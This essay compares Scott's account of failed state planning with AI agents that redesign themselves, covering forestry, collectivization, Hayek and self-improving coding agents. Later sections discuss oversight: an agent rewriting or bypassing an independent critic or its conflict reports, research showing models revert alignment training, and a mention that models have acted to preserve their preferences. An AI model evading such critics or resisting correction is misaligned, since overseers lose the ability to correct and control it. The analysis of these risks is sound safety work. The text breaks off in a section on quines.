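# How an agent redesigning itself differs from a state planner, and which differences matter

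## How state planning fails, and what it means for an agent to redesign itself

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James C. Scott, an American political scientist who worked mostly on peasant societies, tried to explain why so many large and well-meant schemes to redesign societies ended in disaster. His cases include scientific forestry in Prussia, planned cities, Soviet collective farms and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian farmers into villages. His explanation also serves as a warning about another kind of planner, an advanced artificial agent that redesigns itself by deliberately changing its own code, learned parameters, methods of judgement or goals.

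Unlike a state planner, an agent redesigning itself can store copies of its earlier versions and go back to them. It plans for its own mind, with no population to resist the plan, and it may find out about its mistakes quickly. How much each of these differences matters depends on what made the state schemes fail.

### The German forest

Scott's model case is forestry. In the late eighteenth century the rulers of Prussia and Saxony saw their forests mainly as a source of revenue. Their officials, worried by a growing shortage of wood, wanted to know how much timber they could cut each year without running out. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt at precise measurement on a sample plot. His assistants walked abreast through the trees with boxes of colour-coded nails, one colour for each of five size classes, and tagged every tree with the matching nail. Each assistant started with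 a known number of nails, so subtracting the leftovers gave an inventory of the plot. Mathematicians then worked out how much saleable wood a standardised tree of each size, the *Normalbaum*, would contain. With their tables and some checks in the field, a forester could estimate the stock, growth and yield of an entire forest.

Having described the forest, the foresters then remade it to resemble the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted whole tracts at the same time in straight rows. The old forests had been about three-quarters broadleaf, but the new ones were mostly conifers, especially Norway spruce, a hardy, fast-growing tree with valuable wood. Peasants lost the grazing, food, raw materials and medicines that the old woods had supplied, and the tables recorded none of these losses.

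The scheme was a great success for a long time by the foresters' own measure. A single crop of trees might take eighty years to mature, and the first crop reversed the decline in the wood supply and raised the return on the land. Foresters had originally seen spruce as a way to restore overused mixed woods, but the profits were so large that few tried to return to mixed planting. Forestry schools in France and the United States taught the German method, and the first forester the British hired for India and Burma was German.

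The trouble came with the second planting. According to a forestry text that Scott quotes, the harm took about a century to show clearly, and production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The causes are complicated and only partly understood, but the main one seems to be that the first crop lived off soil that the old forest's litter, dead wood, fungi, insects and birds had built up over a very long time. The foresters had cleared most of these away, so growth fell once the spruce had used up what the soil had stored. Stands of one age and one species also blew down more easily in storms and were an ideal habitat for specialised pests. The feedback was slow, and for the whole first rotation it was also misleading, because the best harvests came from the practice that was exhausting the soil.

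The loss did not ruin the forests permanently. Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2014), in *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, used the region's oldest experimental plots and found that stands of the dominant species, spruce and beech, now add 10 to 30 percent more volume than in 1960. They attribute this mainly to warmer temperatures and longer growing seasons. The faster growth therefore doesn't show that the nineteenth-century decline never happened or that the soil has recovered, and how well spruce grows today can't settle the argument.

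### Why the schemes went ahead, and why they failed

The forest was a commercial disappointment, but the disasters Scott most wanted to explain, including Soviet collectivization and China's Great Leap Forward, killed very large numbers of people. He argues that disasters on this scale require four conditions together. First, officials must have made the society legible, which means they have simplified it with fixed surnames, land registers and standard measures so that a central government can understand, count and direct its people. This gives them the capacity to carry out a large scheme. Second, they must hold a high-modernist ideology, Scott's term for an uncritical faith that planners can redesign society comprehensively on scientific principles, which gives them the desire to do so. Third, an authoritarian state must be willing to use its full coercive power to impose the plan. Fourth,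 the society must be too weak to resist, usually because of war, revolution or economic collapse. In the book's third chapter, *Authoritarian High Modernism*, Scott counts three conditions because he combines the simplification with the ideology, but this makes little difference to his argument.

High modernists borrowed the prestige of science without its scepticism, and they tended to judge whether an arrangement was rational by its appearance, looking for straight streets, right angles and bare ground between the trees. Strong versions of high modernism also meant a break with the past. If rational thought could give one correct answer to every practical question, then inherited habits of farming or family life carried no authority until an expert had re-examined them, and centuries of success did not count in their favour.

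The four elements explain why a scheme goes ahead at full size with nobody able to stop it, but not why it fails, since a plan could go ahead that way and still work. After listing the elements, Scott says he has not yet explained why the plans failed. His separate explanation is that every formal order depends on informal processes that it cannot create or maintain by itself. A plan that does not allow for those processes, or suppresses them, causes its own failure.

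An agent that redesigns itself has no police and no peasantry, so it lacks two of the four elements almost by definition. That would come close to settling the comparison in the agent's favour if the elements caused the failures, but it settles much less if the failures came from a dependence on things that the plan left out.

Scott's best illustration of the dependence is the work-to-rule strike, in which workers stay on the job but follow the official rules to the letter. Production nearly stops, because the rulebook leaves out much of what workers normally do to keep the factory running.

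He takes a fuller example from a study of two East German factories in the years before 1989. Both had old machinery, poor raw materials, too few spare parts and a quota that determined everyone's bonus. In each, two low-ranking employees were indispensable. One was a jack-of-all-trades who kept the machines going with improvised repairs and hid flaws in the product. The other was a dealer who drove across the country in a Trabant full of soap powder, wine and cosmetics to barter for the valves and tools that official channels could not deliver in time. Neither job appeared on the official organization chart, and a reformer who abolished both for that reason would have stopped the factory.

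Scott's word for what these two people had is *mētis*, a term from classical Greek. It means practical knowledge that comes only from experience, keeps a system working, and is not written in any plan. Planners can destroy it as well as ignore it. Soviet collectivization treated farmers as factory hands and so, in Scott's judgement, wiped out many of their skills, though how many is uncertain. He describes a congress of Soviet agricultural specialists, held not long after 1989, where nearly everyone despaired over what three generations of collective farming had done to rural initiative and skill. A woman from Novosibirsk scolded them, saying that country people could never have survived sixty years of collectivization without using their wits.

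The forest is a slightly loose example of practical knowledge, because no peasant or forester knew how fungi and insects build soil. What disappeared there was a working process, not anyone's skill. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, makes a similar complaint in a *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex. He thinks a farmer's feel for his own land is different from a city's gradual growth into a workable shape, and he suspects a sleight of hand in treating them as one. The complaint is fair, but the two can still be grouped together when explaining failure, because a planner who works from a simplified description destroys both by not knowing they are there. The remedies differ because a planner can ask the farmer about his land but has no one to ask about how the soil forms.

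### The failure chain

The six links below are a reconstruction of Scott's explanation from his cases and closing chapter, ordered so that each sets up the next. Scott himself never presents the explanation as a sequence of steps.

1. A narrow measure of success. Out of everything that a system does, the planner picks one quantity to increase. In the German forests the aim was to "deliver the greatest possible constant volume of wood", and fodder, thatch, resin and medicinal bark counted for nothing.

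2. A simplified map of the system. The planner records what bears on the chosen quantity and treats the rest as constant or irrelevant. Such a map can be quite accurate about what it includes. The foresters' tables predicted timber well; they had no column for fungi.

3. Wholesale replacement to fit the map. The planner stops describing the system and rebuilds it, over its whole extent and more or less at once. Omissions that were harmless on paper now have effects, because whatever the map lacked, the new system lacks too.

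4. Loss of unrecorded practical knowledge. The skills and processes that kept the old system going disappear along with it. Nobody wrote them down, so nobody misses them at first, and the new system may run for a good while on what they left behind, as the first spruce did.

5. Correction that is missing, distorted or late. It is missing where the people who see the damage have no way to make the planner listen, distorted where the measure of success leaves the damage out, and late where the damage takes longer to appear than the planner waits. Foresters were already warning of disease and poor soil under single-species planting in the 1880s, but the figures that mattered to the forest administration had been excellent for decades.

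6. No way back. When the planner finally accepts that the change was a mistake, the old system has gone, and so have the means of rebuilding it.

German foresters tried to repair the damage by putting up boxes for the birds that had once nested in hollow trees, raising ant colonies that local schoolchildren looked after, and reintroducing several species of spider. The forests still consisted of a single kind of conifer, and the results were mixed. Scott writes that the planners of the twentieth-century schemes did improvise when surprises came, but the first intervention had been so large that they could not correct many of their mistakes. He therefore advises preferring changes that are easy to undo.

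The first steps, a narrow measure and a simplified map, are ordinary. Scott accepts that almost any analysis needs some abstraction, and in *Authoritarian High Modernism* he points out that a city map showing every pothole and bush would be nearly as large as the city. These simplifications do no harm while they stay on paper. The damage comes from replacing existing arrangements wholesale and losing practical knowledge. Whether it remains a setback or becomes a disaster depends on how soon people correct the mistake and whether they can still reverse the change.

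Each of the four elements of disaster contributes to a particular part of this chain. Legibility gives planners the map, high modernism gives them the confidence to replace everything at once, and an authoritarian state gives them the force to do it. A society too weak to resist is usually also too weak to make its complaints heard, which partly explains why correction came so late.

The chain gives us a way to test the differences between an agent and a state. A difference removes the failure only if it cuts a link that the failure needs. Other differences may weaken a link, leave the chain unchanged, or make part of it worse. Suppose Beckmann's successors had measured every trunk to the nearest cubic centimetre. Their map would have been better, but the spruce would have declined on the same schedule, because the map would still have left out the soil. Now suppose they had measured as roughly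 as before but planted spruce on only a tenth of the land. The same loss of 20 to 30 percent on that tenth would have reduced their total timber by something like 2 to 3 percent, and they would have had nine-tenths of the old forest left for comparison. This change cuts the chain at wholesale replacement, and it works even if no one ever learns about fungi.

The chain describes only one kind of failure. A planner can also fail through bad aims or incompetence, and removing a link does not protect against those. Having all six links does not guarantee collapse either. Scott allows that a simplified system may be fairly stable where the shocks it meets are modest and predictable.

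### How far to trust the account

Critics of the book have mostly objected to its choice of cases. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, DeLong (1999) asks why it opens with German forestry and not with the opposite case, England a century or so earlier, where people had learned through systematic experiment and analysis which crop rotations, nutrients and mixtures of farming gave the highest sustainable yield. Alexander adds the Green Revolution, in which scientific farming methods saved millions of lives, and modern timber plantations, which seem to do well enough. He also cites the Meiji Restoration, the rapid remaking of Japan's state and economy after 1868, in which reformers changed nearly everything at once with great success.

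The objection has force, because finding the same features in a collection of disasters doesn't show how often those features occur in schemes that turned out well. The failure chain therefore describes a mechanism and doesn't estimate how often large redesigns go wrong. But not all the successes count against the mechanism. Scott himself mentions that under the Meiji reforms, technical teams of three studied what farmers had already invented before taking the innovations to the laboratory to perfect them. On this evidence, Japan's agricultural reformers kept the practical knowledge that other planners threw away. England's improvers worked by experiment, so they found mistakes in time to correct them. In both cases a link in the failure chain seems to be missing, so neither looks like a refutation, although two cases chosen after the fact cannot prove much.

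DeLong also points out that the core of Scott's argument is not new. The economist Friedrich Hayek had already objected to central planning because the knowledge a planner would need is scattered among people on the spot, and no hierarchy can collect it. DeLong complains that Scott fails to acknowledge this earlier work, but the overlap is some reason to think the argument is sound, since Scott and Hayek had very different politics and reached the same conclusion from different material. They disagree about markets. Scott regards a market as one more formal system, which depends on law, trust and habits of cooperation that it cannot produce itself.

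Readers also disagree about which part of Scott's account explains the failures. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* argues that the book should have been mainly a critique of authoritarianism, and that Scott, as an anarchist, ends up rejecting every attempt to find or create order. Daniel Little, in *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), finds a more moderate book, hostile to authoritarian power but not to science, whose lesson is to respect local knowledge and let the people affected by a policy help design it. The text supports Little's reading. Scott denies that he is making a blanket case against planning or even against high modernism. He credits state simplifications with public health programmes, social security and equality before the law, and he counts the first land reforms in Bolshevik Russia and revolutionary China among the simplifications that freed millions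 of people from near-serfdom. He objects to planning that leaves no room for know-how from outside the plan. Still, authoritarian power may be the main cause of the failures, and if it is, the comparison with an agent that rules nobody is much weaker.

### What it means for an agent to redesign itself

Self-redesign here means any deliberate change an agent makes to its own code, learned parameters, methods of judgement or goals. It excludes ordinary learning, such as a program getting better at draughts by adjusting its estimates under a learning rule it cannot change.

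Changing an agent at one level can be very different from changing it at another. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a present-day agent as a foundation model with a scaffold around it. The foundation model is a large neural network whose behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers set by training. The scaffold is the surrounding code: instructions, memory, tools and the logic that decides what happens next. Changes to the scaffold are usually faster to make and easier to reverse than changes to the parameters.

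The next level is the agent's methods of judgement, which it uses to decide whether a change is an improvement. Some systems already alter these methods to a degree. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) mentions one, RQGM, that evolves its evaluation criteria while it searches for better versions. The last level is the agent's goals, which determine what counts as better or worse. In the coding agents described below, the designers fix the goal when they choose the tasks.

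Most experiments so far concern the surrounding code and follow the pattern of *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so the newer system relies on trials. It starts with one coding agent in an archive, which stores every version that can still be used. In each round, the system draws a parent from the archive, and a language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes an improvement. The parent then makes the change to its own code, producing a child. The system scores the child on a benchmark, a fixed set of programming tasks with checkable answers, and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*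 (He, 2026) gives the rule for drawing parents. An agent's chance is proportional to σ(10(s − 0.5))/(1 + c), where s is its score between 0 and 1, c is the number of its children, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An agent with no children gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves half the tasks and about 0.05 if it solves a fifth of them. Agents with high scores and few children are therefore the most likely parents, but weak agents always have some chance.

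*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) calls this arrangement the standard structure. The first system improved from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repair tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a successor, built on a different model, at 78 percent on a subset of sixty tasks.

The comparison depends equally on what these agents cannot change. In the original system, the parameters of the underlying model stay frozen, and the agent cannot change the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent rewrite the procedure that generates its edits, but the model and the evaluation remain fixed, as does the choice of parents in the main experiments. None of these systems redesigns its parameters, standards and goals together, which is the case where Scott's warning would matter most.

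Agents that redesign themselves still share the first link in the chain of failure, a narrow measure of success. A benchmark score is one, much as the volume of timber was. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* notes the familiar worry that repeatedly optimizing against one fixed set of tasks produces agents suited to little else.

Competition might push advanced agents to redesign themselves much further than these systems do, since an agent that declined would fall behind rivals that redesigned themselves. The gap could also widen, because an agent that gets better at redesigning itself can carry out its next redesign sooner.

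## Whether it matters that no subjects resist

People resisted many of the schemes Scott describes. Peasants fled to the towns, hid grain, killed their animals or worked as little as they safely could, and plans that assumed willing labour failed. An agent changing its own code meets no such resistance. The process rewriting a memory store can read its contents, and a planning routine due for deletion runs no slower than before. If resistance wrecked the state schemes, an agent avoids their main problem and Scott's warning hardly applies to it.

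Soviet collectivization is the best case for this view. In late 1929 Stalin decided to force the whole peasantry onto collective farms, mainly to secure grain, and sent twenty-five thousand party members from the towns to carry this out. By March 1930 about 55 percent of peasant households had joined, at least on paper, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Liquidation of the Kulaks as a Class*. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over. The figures below come from the CIA's *Livestock Numbers and Meat Production in the USSR* (1953), whose analysts relied on Soviet statistics and warned that these might contain propaganda and honest mistakes.

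| Summer count, in millions | 1922 | 1928 | 1933 | 1938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 24.1 | 33.5 | 16.6 | 17.5 |
| Cattle | 45.8 | 70.5 | 38.4 | 63.2 |
| Pigs | 12.1 | 26.0 | 12.1 | 30.6 |
| Sheep and goats | 91.1 | 146.7 | 50.2 | 102.5 |

Between 1928 and 1933 the Soviet Union lost well over half of its farm animals, including about half of its plough horses. Slaughter by their owners explains only part of the loss. The CIA analysts also blamed disease, which spread when the new farms crowded animals together, and poor feeding, handling and housing. Those deaths would probably have happened even if every peasant had cooperated, because the collective farms lacked much of what households knew about keeping animals alive.

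Shuo Chen and Xiaohuan Lan measured the loss of draught animals more cleanly in China, by comparing counties that began to collectivize in 1955 with others that began a year later. According to the American Economic Association's summary of their work, they estimate that collectivization reduced the number of animals by 7.4 to 9.5 million, or 12 to 15 percent, because peasants who disliked the price they were offered killed their animals and kept the meat and hides.

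Scott identifies three sources of failure in Soviet agriculture, only one of which is resistance. Unfree labourers dragged their feet, the central administration could not respond to local knowledge or conditions, and the political system gave officials little reason to adapt to the farmers or bargain with them. An agent with compliant components avoids the foot-dragging, but its planning process could still respond badly to what those components need.

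### Obstruction, warning and repair

Resistance obstructed state plans, but it also showed planners that something was wrong, and the people who evaded a plan often kept it going by breaking its rules. Obstruction, warning and repair differ in value, and an agent without subjects may lose all three at once.

In the years before collectivization, peasant resistance both obstructed the state and warned it. During the civil war the Bolsheviks sent armed bands to seize grain, and by one estimate the seizures set off more than 150 separate uprisings. Lenin judged the peasant revolts more dangerous than all the White armies put together. With the cities close to starving, the party gave way in early 1921, stopped the seizures and allowed free trade and small property. By 1928 the number of cattle had risen by more than half. The end of the civil war and of two years of drought must have helped,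 but the CIA analysts attributed part of the increase to high prices and to a policy that every farm household should keep its own animals.

A decade later, the same warning had the opposite effect. The novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to Stalin that peasants along the Don were close to starving. Stalin answered that the region's grain growers were committing sabotage and waging a "'quiet' war against Soviet power". He took the warning as evidence about the peasants' loyalty rather than about his plan. He had some grounds for distrust, since villages had long hidden land from the census to avoid taxes. Penner (1998), in *The Agrarian "Strike" of 1932-33*, also treats the peasants' conduct as a strike, which the famine broke, and cites a toll of 6.7 to 8 million deaths.

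Repair is easier to miss because it looks like cooperation. Collective farms were fairly good at growing wheat and rye but poor at producing fruit, vegetables, eggs and milk. Most of these came from the tiny private plots that members worked in their spare time. According to CIA figures, private owners still held 69 percent of the cattle and 71 percent of the pigs at the start of 1938. By then the government had relaxed its collectivization drive and encouraged members to keep their own animals, which is one reason the recorded herds grew again, along with good harvests and better counting.

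Improvised repairs reduce the harm a bad plan does, but they also make it harder to see the failures that might have ended it. The two East German factories that depended on a fixer and a trader paid for the trader's barter goods out of their own funds. Each quota they met with bartered parts and disguised flaws made the official plan look sounder than it was. Scott thinks such improvisation did more than the state's planning to keep collective farming going for sixty years.

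Whether an agent's components can make up for faults in a redesign depends on what they are. Ordinary program code only follows its instructions, as workers do in a work-to-rule strike, so a redesign that leaves something out will tend to fail quickly and visibly at that point. A language model inside the agent can improvise. It may infer the meaning of a garbled instruction or find a way around a missing tool, which keeps the agent's score up while the fault remains. An agent built from such models may therefore contain components that act as fixers, even though it has no subjects who resist.

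### Failure without resisters

Scott remarks that trees, unlike taxpayers, are not political actors, yet the planted forests declined. Villagers kept grazing animals and collecting firewood where the foresters had forbidden it, but that isn't why the second crop of spruce grew poorly. The soil would have deteriorated even if they had obeyed completely. The failure chain can therefore run from start to finish without resistance.

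The absence of resistance affects how bad a failure is and for whom, but it gives no reason to expect that a redesign will work. The forests lost 20 to 30 percent of their timber, whereas collectivization killed millions of people, largely because the Soviet state set out to crush those who resisted. An agent has no reason to starve its own subroutines, so those deaths have no counterpart inside it. But people who depend on the agent can suffer from its mistakes even if its components cannot.

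The absence of resistance makes an agent's position worse than a state planner's in one respect. A society too weak to resist is one of Scott's four conditions for disaster, and he thought high-modernist ambitions could lead to useful reform where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens. States usually faced so weak a society only for a time, but an agent whose components cannot object meets this condition permanently. No opposition slows a wholesale replacement or helps correct the plan.

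How much an agent loses by having no subjects who resist depends on whether resistance mainly weakens every change or warns of bad ones. Suppose the agent makes ten redesigns, of which nine each bring a gain of 1 and one does harm of 20, for a net loss of 11. Opposition that halved the effect of every change would reduce the loss to 5.5. If the bad redesign did harm of only 5, the agent would gain 4 overall, and the same opposition would reduce that gain to 2. A warning that stopped only the bad redesign would leave a gain of 9 in either case. A reliable warning therefore helps whenever some plans are bad, while weakening every change helps only when plans are bad on average.

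### Whether a mind has parts that resist

The claim also assumes that a mind is a single thing, with no parts that could object. Philosophers have long doubted this. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates describes a just city because he thinks it will help him define justice in a person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* explains. The city has rulers, soldiers and workers. The soul has reason, spirit (the source of anger and the love of honour) and appetite, and the soul is just if reason rules and the other two keep to their places. On this view, a mind does have parts that can object, since spirit and appetite can resist reason.

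Bernard Williams (1973), in *The Analogy of City and Soul in Plato's Republic*, argued that Plato's comparison between city and soul breaks down. The University of Vermont lecture notes *Bernard Williams on "The analogy of city and soul in the Republic"* set out his reasoning. Plato seems to hold that a city is just because its people are, and that justice has the same explanation in a city as in a soul. The workers, who are the majority, correspond to appetite. If appetite governs each of them, most citizens are unjust, and so is the city. If instead the workers have enough reason to control their appetites, it is hard to see why they still count as the appetitive class. Appetite in the soul would also have to contain a little reason of its own, which would need parts of its own, and so on without end. Plato could say that only the rulers need to be just, but then the city's order may rest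 on holding the workers down without their agreement.

Williams was writing about justice, but his objection also bears on resistance. A worker is a whole person, and the ability to reason that lets him refuse an order also lets him explain what is wrong with it or quietly correct it. An appetite can only exert pressure. Most components of an agent are more like appetites, so they can obstruct a change but can't explain what is wrong with it. The exception is an agent made of several language models, each of which can reason about the whole task. This creates no regress, because the parts of each model don't also have to reason. Each model could object to a redesign and explain why, provided the designers had left it free to do so.

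George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist, describes inner conflict as a conflict between a person's interests at different times. He starts from the claim that people discount a delayed reward steeply at first and more gently later, roughly as V = A/(1 + kD), where A is the size of the reward, D the delay and k a measure of impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day and a person can have 60 on one day or 100 the next. Ten days before the 60 is available, the two rewards are worth about 5.5 and 8.3, so the person plans to wait for the 100. When the day comes, the 100 is worth only 50, so the interest in the immediate reward overrides the plan and the person takes the 60.

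Ainslie compares the remedy to a bargain between parties who must keep dealing with one another. A person treats today's choice as a precedent, so giving in now means expecting to give in later. If the same choice comes up four days in a row and the person decides all four together, taking the 60 each time is worth 125 today and waiting is worth about 128, so the person now prefers to wait, even though today's rewards are the same.

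This may not really be bargaining, since tomorrow's self can't make an offer or punish today's self for breaking a deal. The arithmetic requires only that what a person does now is good evidence of what he will do next time. Either way, a later self can defeat a plan by not carrying it out, and someone who has abandoned the same diet four times has learned something about the diet. An artificial agent need not have this conflict. If it discounts by the same factor for every day of delay, the passing of time alone never reverses its preferences. It would then keep to its plans more reliably, but would lose the evidence about them that relapses provide.

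Trained neural networks show something closer to inertia. After a language model's main training, developers usually train it further on a much smaller set of examples to make it safer or more helpful. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, tested how easily this further training is undone. They saved copies of a model at successive points, then trained earlier copies on the data for later ones and later copies on the data for earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier data gave the lower training error in every model and dataset they tried. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), they explain this by the original training data vastly outweighing the later examples and so influencing the model far more.

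Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived an expression for this pull. In a simplified case, where training on one word does not spill over to others, it is

R = −a·Σp² + (1 − a)·Σq²

Here a is the probability that the model will give an acceptable answer, the p's are the probabilities of each possible next word when the answer is acceptable, and the q's are the same for unacceptable answers. The squares of either set sum to 1 if only one word is possible and to 0.1 if ten are equally likely. When a is 0.9, the unacceptable answers have ten equally likely words and the acceptable answers always use the same word, R is −0.89, a strong pull away from acceptable behaviour. If the acceptable answers also have ten equally likely words, R is only −0.08. When a is 0.1 and both kinds of answer vary equally, R becomes positive, and the pull is away from unacceptable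 behaviour.

The experiments fit this account. Huang and colleagues trained models of two to eight billion parameters to answer safely, then trained them on unsafe answers. Safety quickly fell to about its starting level, however long the safety training had lasted. Models trained on bad answers lost their bad behaviour just as readily when trained on harmless ones. Even general instruction data unrelated to safety eroded the safety training, and did so faster where that training had used narrow, repetitive examples. An agent that retrains itself could therefore undo one redesign by carrying out an unrelated one.

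This inertia obstructs change, but it is a poor warning that a change is a mistake. A peasant killed his cow because of what the collective farm would do to him, but a network reverts from improvements and mistakes alike. How fast it reverts may show how narrow the training was, but not whether the change was a good idea. Reversion can also be incomplete in ways that are hard to detect. When Huang and colleagues returned models to roughly their original scores and then repeated the first stage of training, the models that had trained longer the first time relearned faster. They therefore advise developers not to judge a model by its behaviour alone.

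They did not measure the forces directly, and their theory covers one kind of training on limited data, so it may not hold for the largest models. The theory also doesn't apply to today's self-editing coding agents as long as they change only the code around the model, because that code stays as the last edit left it. In some experiments, language models have acted to preserve their current preferences, which is closer to resistance in the political sense.

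### What could replace the warning

A designer could have components report conflict. A memory store might record each request for something that the last redesign deleted, and a language model might log each time it had to work around its instructions. Such reports would reveal the kind of repairs that the East German fixer kept hidden, and would take few resources to produce. But the agent can rewrite the component that makes the reports, or give them less weight. A component might also report conflict over any change that would replace it, even a good one.

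An agent would find it harder to silence an independent critic, meaning a separate system with different training and its own sources of information, whose parameters and instructions the agent could not edit. A copy of the agent would be a weak critic because it would probably overlook the same things. The fixed benchmarks used to test today's coding agents already provide some independence, since a version that scores badly is less likely to be used to produce later versions. But a benchmark detects only problems that affect its own tasks, whereas peasants could complain of harms that no official had thought to measure.

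Critics can be right and independent and still be ignored. German foresters were warning about pure spruce by the 1880s, but the planting went on. Planners can sometimes ignore a revolt too. The Bolsheviks yielded in 1921 because the cities were starving and the state could not seize enough grain. In 1932 the peasants were again withholding grain, but by then the state could take what it wanted and let them go hungry. The outcome depended on whether the resisters could withhold something the planner needed.

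Recording a critic's objections in a log gives the critic nothing to withhold. It would have some of the power peasants once had to withhold grain if no redesign could take effect without its consent, or if it controlled the agent's computing time or access to outside systems. A critic with a veto would sometimes block a good change, but requiring it to name a particular loss that a third party can check would limit this. The critic would still lose its power if the agent could bypass it, as the peasants lost theirs once the state had put them on farms where it could count the harvest and take its share.

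## Whether one mind knows itself better than a state knows its people

A planner would not need to hear objections if it already knew what the objectors would say. State planners seldom did, because they knew little about the lives they rearranged. An agent that redesigns itself is planning for its own mind, and it may be able to read all of it from a disk, without a census or informants. State planners were ignorant for two different reasons, and how much this access helps the agent depends on those reasons.

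### Dispersed knowledge and tacit knowledge

One reason is that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among many people, which is the basis of Hayek's objection to central planning. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which DeLong quotes, Hayek added that this scattered knowledge is often incomplete and contradictory. Hayek's opponents before the war, led by the economist Oskar Lange, thought a planning board could overcome this by imitating a market in its own procedures. Hayek replied that the board would still lack the facts. He thought it "a somewhat comic fiction" that a central planner could hold a full inventory of the materials and tools available to the manager of a single plant.

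Scott puts more weight on the other reason, which is that much practical knowledge is hard to put into words even for the person who has it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit and said that we know more than we can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't say which features they went by. DeLong's examples include the flick of the wrist that gets a supermarket scanner to read a bar code, and a lecturer's sense of having lost the audience.

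Dispersed knowledge and tacit knowledge pose separate problems, and either can occur without the other. The stock of a thousand warehouses is dispersed, but a planner could find it out by telephoning each one. A potter's touch belongs to one person, yet the potter couldn't convey it over the telephone. Better communication solves the problem of dispersal, but a planner who depends on tacit skill has to learn it by long practice or leave it alone where it works.

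Scott rejects the comparison with Hayek that DeLong draws. He writes in his introduction that his criticisms of the planning state are not a case for the unfettered markets of Hayek and Milton Friedman, because large markets standardise things much as bureaucracies do. DeLong thinks Scott does not demonstrate this claim. He says that people buy tasteless machine-picked tomatoes because they are cheap, and that when a firm tries to redesign jobs so they no longer require its workers' skill, a competitor that values the skill usually takes its business.

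Whoever is right about markets, the dispute helps explain why Hayek had little need to distinguish the two problems. For his purposes, a market addressed both, because it lets people act on facts they have reported to nobody and use skills they can't describe. The two problems separate only when one mind holds all the knowledge.

Having one mind removes most of the dispersal. The agent's planning process can read any file or parameter as often as needed, without relying on officials who might lie or forget. This weakens the second link in the failure chain, the simplified map, because nothing forces the agent to leave any number out. But a parameter with the value 0.031 means nothing by itself. A network's ability to spot a bug in a program comes from the joint effect of a great many such numbers, none of which is an instruction for doing it, so the skill is as tacit as the potter's even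 though it is all stored in one file.

Information is also dispersed, in a way, inside the network. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains how researchers looked for a single neuron for each concept but found that overlapping combinations of neurons represented concepts. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". An observer would then learn very little about the concept from neuron 1 alone, much as a planner would learn little about the price of grain from one shopkeeper's order book.

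### Hayek's argument that no mind can fully explain itself

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), a book on theoretical psychology, Hayek tried to prove that a brain can never completely explain its own operations.

He starts from the idea that a brain is an apparatus for classifying. To perceive something is to sort it into classes, and to explain something is to build a model of it by classifying many elements together. He measures an object's complexity by the number of headings under which the apparatus classifies it. If there are 20 yes-or-no headings, 20 answers describe any one object. But an apparatus that responds differently to every distinguishable object needs a separate response for each of the 2²⁰ combinations of answers, a little over a million. With m attributes that can each take n values, the number is nᵐ. So the apparatus has to be far more complex than anything it sorts.

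Hayek adds that building a model widens the gap, because the brain must represent how each element would behave in circumstances other than the present ones. He concludes that nothing can fully explain an object as complex as itself. A more complex brain might explain ours, but it could not fully explain its own workings. A mind can't avoid this limit by explaining itself one piece at a time, because in Hayek's theory a mental process is defined by its relations to all the others, so fully explaining one would require fully explaining the rest.

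He illustrates the point with a calculating machine that can show no number higher than 999,999,999. There are 500,000,000 ways of adding two different numbers to get that total, and nearly as many for the total just below it. The machine therefore can't count the operations it can perform, because the answer is too large for it to show.

According to *Beyond Complexity* (2011), Hayek's readers commonly use this argument to support his case against designing societies by reason. But it proves less than he concluded from it. The counting shows that an apparatus that can distinguish every possible object of some kind must be more complex than any one of those objects. An agent examining itself has only one object to explain and can ignore all the minds it might have been. Hayek could answer that an explanation must also cover what would happen if some of the parts were different. That is a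 fair answer for redesign, because an agent choosing between possible changes needs to know what each would do. His argument is therefore weak against an agent that only wants to describe itself, but stronger against one that wants to compare many possible successors.

A self-model can also be useful without being complete, as Hayek himself explains. He distinguishes a detailed explanation from an "explanation of the principle", which covers only what a whole class of things have in common. We may fully understand how waves form on water and still never predict the shape of a particular wave. The calculating machine could do something similar if it rounded its numbers. There are about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of different numbers whose total it can show, and that rounded figure fits easily on a nine-digit display.

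Hayek adds that people who knew only the principle on which the brain works might be able to build a machine that predicts what a brain will do. An agent has an advantage here because it can add hardware and build an examiner larger than itself, whereas people cannot enlarge their brains. The advantage shrinks when the agent designs a successor more capable than itself, because the version making the prediction is then simpler than the one it has to predict.

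### What a program can find out about itself

It may seem that a complete self-description is impossible for a simpler reason. No finite text can contain a full copy of itself as one of its parts, because a part is shorter than the whole. Programs avoid the problem by generating the copy. The trick works in English too:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

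Carrying out this instruction produces an exact copy of it. The quoted half is used twice, once as text to copy and once as a description of the rest. Programmers call a program that prints its own code in this way a quine.

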